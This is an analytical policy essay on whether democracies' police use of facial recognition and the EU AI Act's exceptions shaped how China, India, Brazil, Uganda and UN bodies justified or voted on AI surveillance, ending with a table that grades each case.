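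On 31 August 2022, the UN human rights office published its assessment of Xinjiang (OHCHR, 2022), and China issued a long rebuttal. According to Al Jazeera's *UN, China present opposed reports on Uighurs in Xinjiang*, China said in the rebuttal that security cameras in Xinjiang's public places were consistent with international practice, denied that they targeted any ethnic group, and compared them with cameras in the United States and Britain.

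This is the most direct example of a government citing democratic surveillance to defend its own, and it fits the theory that criticised governments gain an excuse. It does not show that the excuse changed anything, since Xinjiang's police had been using software to decide whom to detain since at least 2017. The comparison also does not address the main accusation, that the authorities had singled out Muslims and detained them on a huge scale. Cameras in public places were only one part of that system.

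China has since gone back to other arguments. Human Rights Watch (2024) reports that when UN members reviewed China's human rights record in 2024, China dismissed the Xinjiang assessment as "illegal and void". With that reply, China attacked the UN office's authority, an argument that doesn't depend on whether democracies use surveillance themselves.

The Chinese government also publishes an annual report on human rights in the United States. Surveillance featured prominently in the report on 2013, the year of Edward Snowden's leaks, but that coverage concerned the interception of communications. The reports also cover many other subjects, including gun violence, racism and prisons, so the Chinese government would still have plenty of material if American police stopped using facial recognition.

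### Why the UN refused to debate Xinjiang

On 6 October 2022 the UN Human Rights Council voted 19–17, with 11 abstentions, against debating the Xinjiang assessment. Ukraine, which had abstained, then declared its support for a debate, narrowing the margin to 19–18 (Human Rights Watch, 2022). Two more abstainers could have changed the result by voting in favour.

The proposal was mild. It asked only for a debate and did not mention surveillance, according to the text printed in the Geneva Observer's *Refusal to discuss the human rights situation in China*. Its supporters also offered to make no other proposals on China for two years.

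Diplomatic ties fit the votes better than trade, the most common explanation for the defeat. A Western ambassador told the Geneva Observer that China was the largest trading partner of more than a hundred countries, and another diplomat described heavy pressure from Beijing in the preceding weeks. But China was also the largest trading partner of Japan and South Korea, and both voted for the debate, so trade alone cannot explain the result. Honduras, Paraguay and the Marshall Islands were the only Council members that recognised Taiwan instead of Beijing, and all three voted in favour. Beijing had less to take away from them, although the Marshall Islands also depends heavily on the United States, which could also explain its vote.

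Regional loyalty explains some votes. Eight of the 13 African members voted against the debate, four abstained and only Somalia supported it, according to the roll call in FIDH's *UN Human Rights Council voted against debate on human rights violations* (2022). African governments usually abstain on proposals about a single country, but a study by the campaign group DefendDefenders, cited by the Geneva Observer, found that they were increasingly voting against such proposals.

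The Wire, an Indian news site, counted 17 members of the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation on the Council, of which 12 voted against the debate and four abstained, even though most Uyghurs are Muslim. CIVICUS Lens' *China* reports that Indonesia's delegation expressed deep concern about Muslims in Xinjiang but voted no. The delegation explained that the proposal lacked China's consent and would not achieve meaningful progress.

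That is an argument about sovereignty, and China encouraged other governments to see that it served their interests too. Its ambassador, Chen Xu, warned that any developing country could be the next target (Axios' *UN Human Rights Council rejects debate on Xinjiang abuses* (2022)). Olaf Wientzek of the Konrad Adenauer Foundation, a German political foundation, said some governments opposed the debate because they feared facing a similar one themselves.

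Chen also accused Western countries of ignoring their own abuses, according to DW's *UN Human Rights Council against opening debate on Xinjiang* (2022). The American ambassador, Michèle Taylor, responded during the debate by conceding that no country had a perfect record and that the Council should be free to discuss the United States too, but the proposal still failed.

The newspaper columnist Alex Lo argues that charges of hypocrisy work well against the United States but much less well against countries such as Canada and Sweden (Lo, *Hats off to 'whataboutism' for exposing Western hypocrisy*). Canada and Sweden were among the proposal's eight main sponsors, but the United States and Britain were too, so the vote doesn't show how a proposal from Canada and Sweden alone would have done.

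A vote on Russia the next day is a better test. The Council decided to appoint an independent expert to monitor human rights there, which is a stronger measure than a debate.

| Proposal | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate on Xinjiang, 6 October 2022 | 17 | 19 | 11 |
| Expert on Russia, 7 October 2022 | 17 | 6 | 24 |

China's economic and diplomatic weight explains why 13 more governments voted against the Xinjiang debate on Thursday than against the Russia measure on Friday, although Russia had also lost supporters by invading Ukraine. Western hypocrisy doesn't explain the difference, because it was the same on both days. Nor does fear of becoming the next target, which gave governments as much reason to protect Russia as China.

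Resentment of double standards may still have reduced support, since 30 of the 47 members did not vote yes on either day. No recorded explanation connects this to police cameras in democracies.

Criticism of China continued after the defeat. On 31 October, Canada presented a joint statement on Xinjiang from 50 governments, the largest group to condemn China over the issue up to then (Human Rights Watch's *Record Number of States Condemn China's Persecution of Uyghurs* (2022)). These governments made up about a quarter of the UN's members.

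### What China proposes instead

China promotes its own approach to AI governance, built on sovereignty and development. Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023. In it, China supports privacy and opposes the illegal collection of personal data, but also calls on countries that supply AI to respect the buyer's sovereignty and obey the buyer's laws. If those laws let police identify everyone at an opposition rally, a company can sell them the software to do so and still comply with the initiative.

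China's Global AI Governance Action Plan, published in July 2025, mostly covers computing infrastructure, data, technical standards and help for poorer countries. A year later Xi Jinping opened a conference on AI governance in Shanghai, which the president of Kazakhstan and the prime ministers of Cambodia and Thailand attended (Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference*). China was offering these governments technology and a say in the rules, which can attract a government that has no opinion about surveillance in democracies, such as the cameras in London.

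Chinese companies have also tried to shape technical standards. The *Financial Times* reported in December 2019 that ZTE, Dahua and China Telecom had proposed facial recognition and video monitoring standards at the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's agency for communications technology. The proposals described uses such as police checks in public places and comparing people on camera with a list of suspects. ITU standards are voluntary, but governments in Africa, the Middle East and Asia often adopt them as policy because they lack the resources to write their own.

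A standard that lists watchlist searches as a routine use can make the practice seem normal without anyone defending it. Western delegates would find it awkward to object, since their own police run such searches. But this is only an inference, as the newspaper's account does not show that British or American practice helped the companies. The companies also had an obvious commercial motive to propose standards that suited their products.

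China also has rules on facial recognition, in force since 1 June 2025. An organisation generally cannot make face scans the only way to verify someone's identity if another method would do. Nobody may install the technology in hotel rooms, changing rooms or public toilets. Organisations that hold the facial data of at least 100,000 people must register with the authorities. In public places, cameras that recognise faces must be necessary for public security and marked with clear signs.

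These rules could protect people from a gym or a property manager. They offer much less protection from the police, because the Ministry of Public Security helped write them and the police largely decide what public security needs. Neither these rules nor British law requires a court's permission for a scan, so a Chinese diplomat could fairly say that both countries let police approve their own use of live facial recognition. Unlike in China, however, people in Britain can challenge the police in an independent court, as Edward Bridges did successfully.

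### Two UN resolutions in 2024

The United States and China each led a General Assembly resolution on AI in 2024. The American resolution, in March, asked states to stop using systems that cannot comply with human rights law. The Chinese resolution, adopted without a vote on 1 July, is about capacity-building and urges richer countries to help poorer ones gain access to AI. It also calls for a fair and non-discriminatory business environment, a phrase that China can use against American restrictions on chip exports.

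Undecided states could support both the American and the Chinese resolutions. China co-sponsored the American resolution, and the United States supported the Chinese one, which more than 140 countries co-sponsored. The Chinese text mentions human rights, and the American text mentions development. Neither regulates facial recognition, so the larger number of sponsors for China's resolution does not show whether governments resent Western surveillance. Poorer countries had a more obvious reason to sign it, because it offered them help.

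### Surveillance at the UN's 2026 dialogue

The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026. Delegations from 163 countries took part, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. The dialogue covered human rights but not military uses of AI (Digital Watch's *UN prepares first Global Dialogue on AI governance ahead of Geneva meeting*).

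Surveillance came up mainly in the session on human rights, of which the UN has published an automatic transcript (*Respecting, protecting and promoting human rights*). Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, opened by warning that AI was "fueling mass surveillance". Participants who were surveyed named surveillance and police use of AI among their main worries, after accountability and the effects on children. A speaker from the campaign group Access Now called for binding rules on surveillance technology. ICNL's representative pointed out that the UNESCO recommendation already rules out AI for mass surveillance.

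Governments said much less about surveillance. South Korea named it among the harms of AI, along with deepfakes and discrimination. Ireland and Uruguay focused on women and girls, and Brazil on children, online platforms and journalism. No government in the session mentioned how police in democracies use facial recognition. Speakers had only a few minutes each, and several did not turn up, so their silence is weak evidence of their views, though it suggests the subject was not a priority.

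The Group of 77, a coalition of developing countries that negotiates alongside China, called AI "first and foremost, a development issue" (Group of 77, 2026). It asked for money, training and technology, and for respect for each country's sovereignty and "policy space". It also endorsed human oversight and safeguards against discrimination, but did not mention surveillance. Uruguay, which delivered the statement, has also signed the Council of Europe's AI treaty, so a government can support both approaches.

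China's ambassador, Jia Guide, defined digital sovereignty as the right to choose AI products without being forced to take sides (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Ambassador Jia Guide Delivers Remarks on "Bridging AI Divides"* (2026)). His definition responds to American pressure on countries that buy Chinese technology, but it does not cover what police may do with that technology.

The Freedom Online Coalition had 41 members when it asked governments to base AI governance on human rights law, according to Media Rights Agenda's *Freedom Online Coalition Welcomes UN Global Dialogue on AI*. A rush of new members after the United States left would have suggested that American double standards had kept governments out. No such rush had occurred in the six months since it left, though governments rarely move that fast.

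Campaigners wanted the dialogue's two chairs to recommend bans or moratoriums on the most dangerous uses of AI, including biometric mass surveillance, according to the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026). The chairs instead named four areas of agreement, which the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* summarises. None of them mentions surveillance, though one is that everyone must consider human rights, especially the protection of children, throughout the life of an AI system.

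No government in the human rights session proposed a specific limit on facial recognition, so the outcome doesn't show that undecided states reject democracies' rules on surveillance. The next dialogue, in New York in May 2027, could be a clearer test if a government proposes such a limit.

### India

Feldstein notes that Indian police routinely use facial recognition, including in searches of poor neighbourhoods where many Muslims and migrants live. After riots in Delhi in 2020, the home minister told parliament that software had identified more than 1,100 people, using photographs from sources including driving licences and voter records. Feldstein lists terrorism and insurgency among India's reasons for investing in surveillance.

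India's data protection law of 2023 lets the government exempt any state agency on grounds such as security and public order. The technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, answered critics by saying that the EU's data protection law had 16 exemptions and India's bill only four. His reply is an example of an undecided state using democracies' rules to defend its own powers. Counting exemptions is a poor way to compare laws, though, because one broad exemption can remove more protection than a dozen narrow ones. Vaishnaw was also citing the text of European law, not the conduct of European police, and his argument was about personal data in general rather than AI surveillance.

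India abstained on the Xinjiang debate and gave no explanation at the time, according to the Wire. The foreign ministry said the next day that India had long considered resolutions about individual countries unhelpful. India also has a tense border with China and has faced foreign criticism over Kashmir. Each of these is a more plausible reason to abstain than democracies' own use of surveillance, such as facial recognition in London.

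In February 2026 India hosted an AI summit in New Delhi, where it emphasised "people, planet, and progress" and the interests of developing countries (Digital Watch's *Global Vision for AI Impact and Governance Morning Session Part 2* (2026)). These priorities are close to those of the Group of 77. India would probably have exempted its agencies and kept its distance from Western criticism of China even if no democracy had used AI surveillance. The European exemptions made India's own exemptions a little easier to defend.

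### Brazil copies the EU's exceptions

Brazil has more in common with the democracies that promote rights-based rules. Brazil and Germany proposed the UN's 2013 resolution on digital privacy. But Brazil abstained on Xinjiang, and at the New Delhi summit it argued that only the UN could govern AI inclusively (Digital Watch's *Global Vision for AI Impact and Governance Morning Session Part 1*).

Brazil's police were early users of live facial recognition. At the 2019 Carnival in Salvador, they used it to identify a man wanted for murder who was wearing a costume. São Paulo's Smart Sampa programme now uses a large camera network to find people with outstanding arrest warrants.

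In December 2024 Brazil's Senate passed an AI bill and sent it to the lower house. Like the EU's AI Act, it bans real-time remote biometric identification in publicly accessible places, with listed exceptions.

| Who police may look for | EU AI Act | Brazilian Senate's bill |
|---|---|---|
| Victims and missing people | Certain victims, and missing people | Victims of any crime, and missing people |
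| Suspects | Only for 16 types of serious offence with a maximum sentence of at least four years | For all but minor offences, if a judge agrees and no other evidence is available |
| People caught in the act | No separate exception | Crimes with a sentence of more than two years; police must tell a judge immediately |
| People with an arrest warrant | Only for the 16 types of offence | Any arrest warrant |

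The legal experts who wrote the first draft in 2022 had studied the EU's proposal, and the shared structure and terms are good evidence that they imitated it. But the AI Act's exceptions cannot have given Bahia's police the idea of scanning crowds, because the police were already doing so more than two years before the European Commission proposed the Act.

The bill also departs from the EU's rules in ways that suit Brazilian police. Its exception for arrest warrants, which was not in the first draft, covers exactly what police in Bahia and São Paulo already do. This supports the theory that democracies weaken rules while drafting them, and Brazil did not need a foreign example to do so.

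In one respect the bill is stricter than European law. It bans software that assesses people's risk of committing crimes from their personality or past behaviour, and it omits the word "solely", which narrows the EU's ban. Brazil was therefore not simply looking for loopholes. Brazilian police would probably be using live recognition even without the AI Act, perhaps with no general ban at all instead of a ban with exceptions. The European model may have spread both a limit on surveillance and a justification for it.

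### Why Uganda bought its cameras

Uganda's reasons for buying AI surveillance are unusually well documented. In March 2017 gunmen killed a senior police officer, Andrew Felix Kaweesi, and President Yoweri Museveni responded by ordering cameras for the country's main towns and highways. The government bought a $126 million system from Huawei that included facial recognition.

In a 2019 investigation, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Ugandan officials had gone to Algiers, at Huawei's suggestion, to study the surveillance system there. If they were copying another government, it was also an authoritarian one. The newspaper also reported that Huawei employees had helped Ugandan police spy on the opposition politician Bobi Wine, which the company denied.

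The government publicly justified buying the system as a response to crime, but it was probably also motivated by the threat from the opposition. After protests over Wine's arrest in November 2020, police said they had used the cameras and facial recognition to track down suspects, and they arrested more than 800 people. A political motive would also match Beraja and colleagues' finding in the trade data that less democratic governments bought more Chinese surveillance AI in years of unrest.

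Officials in Kampala already had a supplier, a political motive and a working example in Algiers. There is no sign that Huawei's use of European customers in its advertising reassured them.

### How much did democratic practice matter?

These grades rest mostly on public statements, and officials may be franker in private, as they were in the leaked American cables about torture. A "no" in the second column therefore means only that the public record described here contains no such statement.

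| Case | Did officials cite democratic practice? | Did it plausibly matter? | Would the outcome have been the same without it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's cameras in Xinjiang | Yes, American and British cameras, in 2022 | Only as an excuse | Almost certainly |
| Vote on the Xinjiang debate | China cited Western abuses in general, not surveillance | Perhaps a little, by discouraging votes in favour | Probably |
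| UN dialogue in 2026 | No, in the human rights session | No sign of it | Probably |
| India's exemptions for state agencies | Yes, exemptions in European data law | Slightly, as a defence against critics | Probably |
| Brazil's AI bill | Yes, its drafters studied the EU's proposal | Yes, for the wording of the ban and its exceptions | The bill would differ, but police use probably would not |
| Uganda's cameras | No; officials studied Algeria's system | Unlikely | Very probably |
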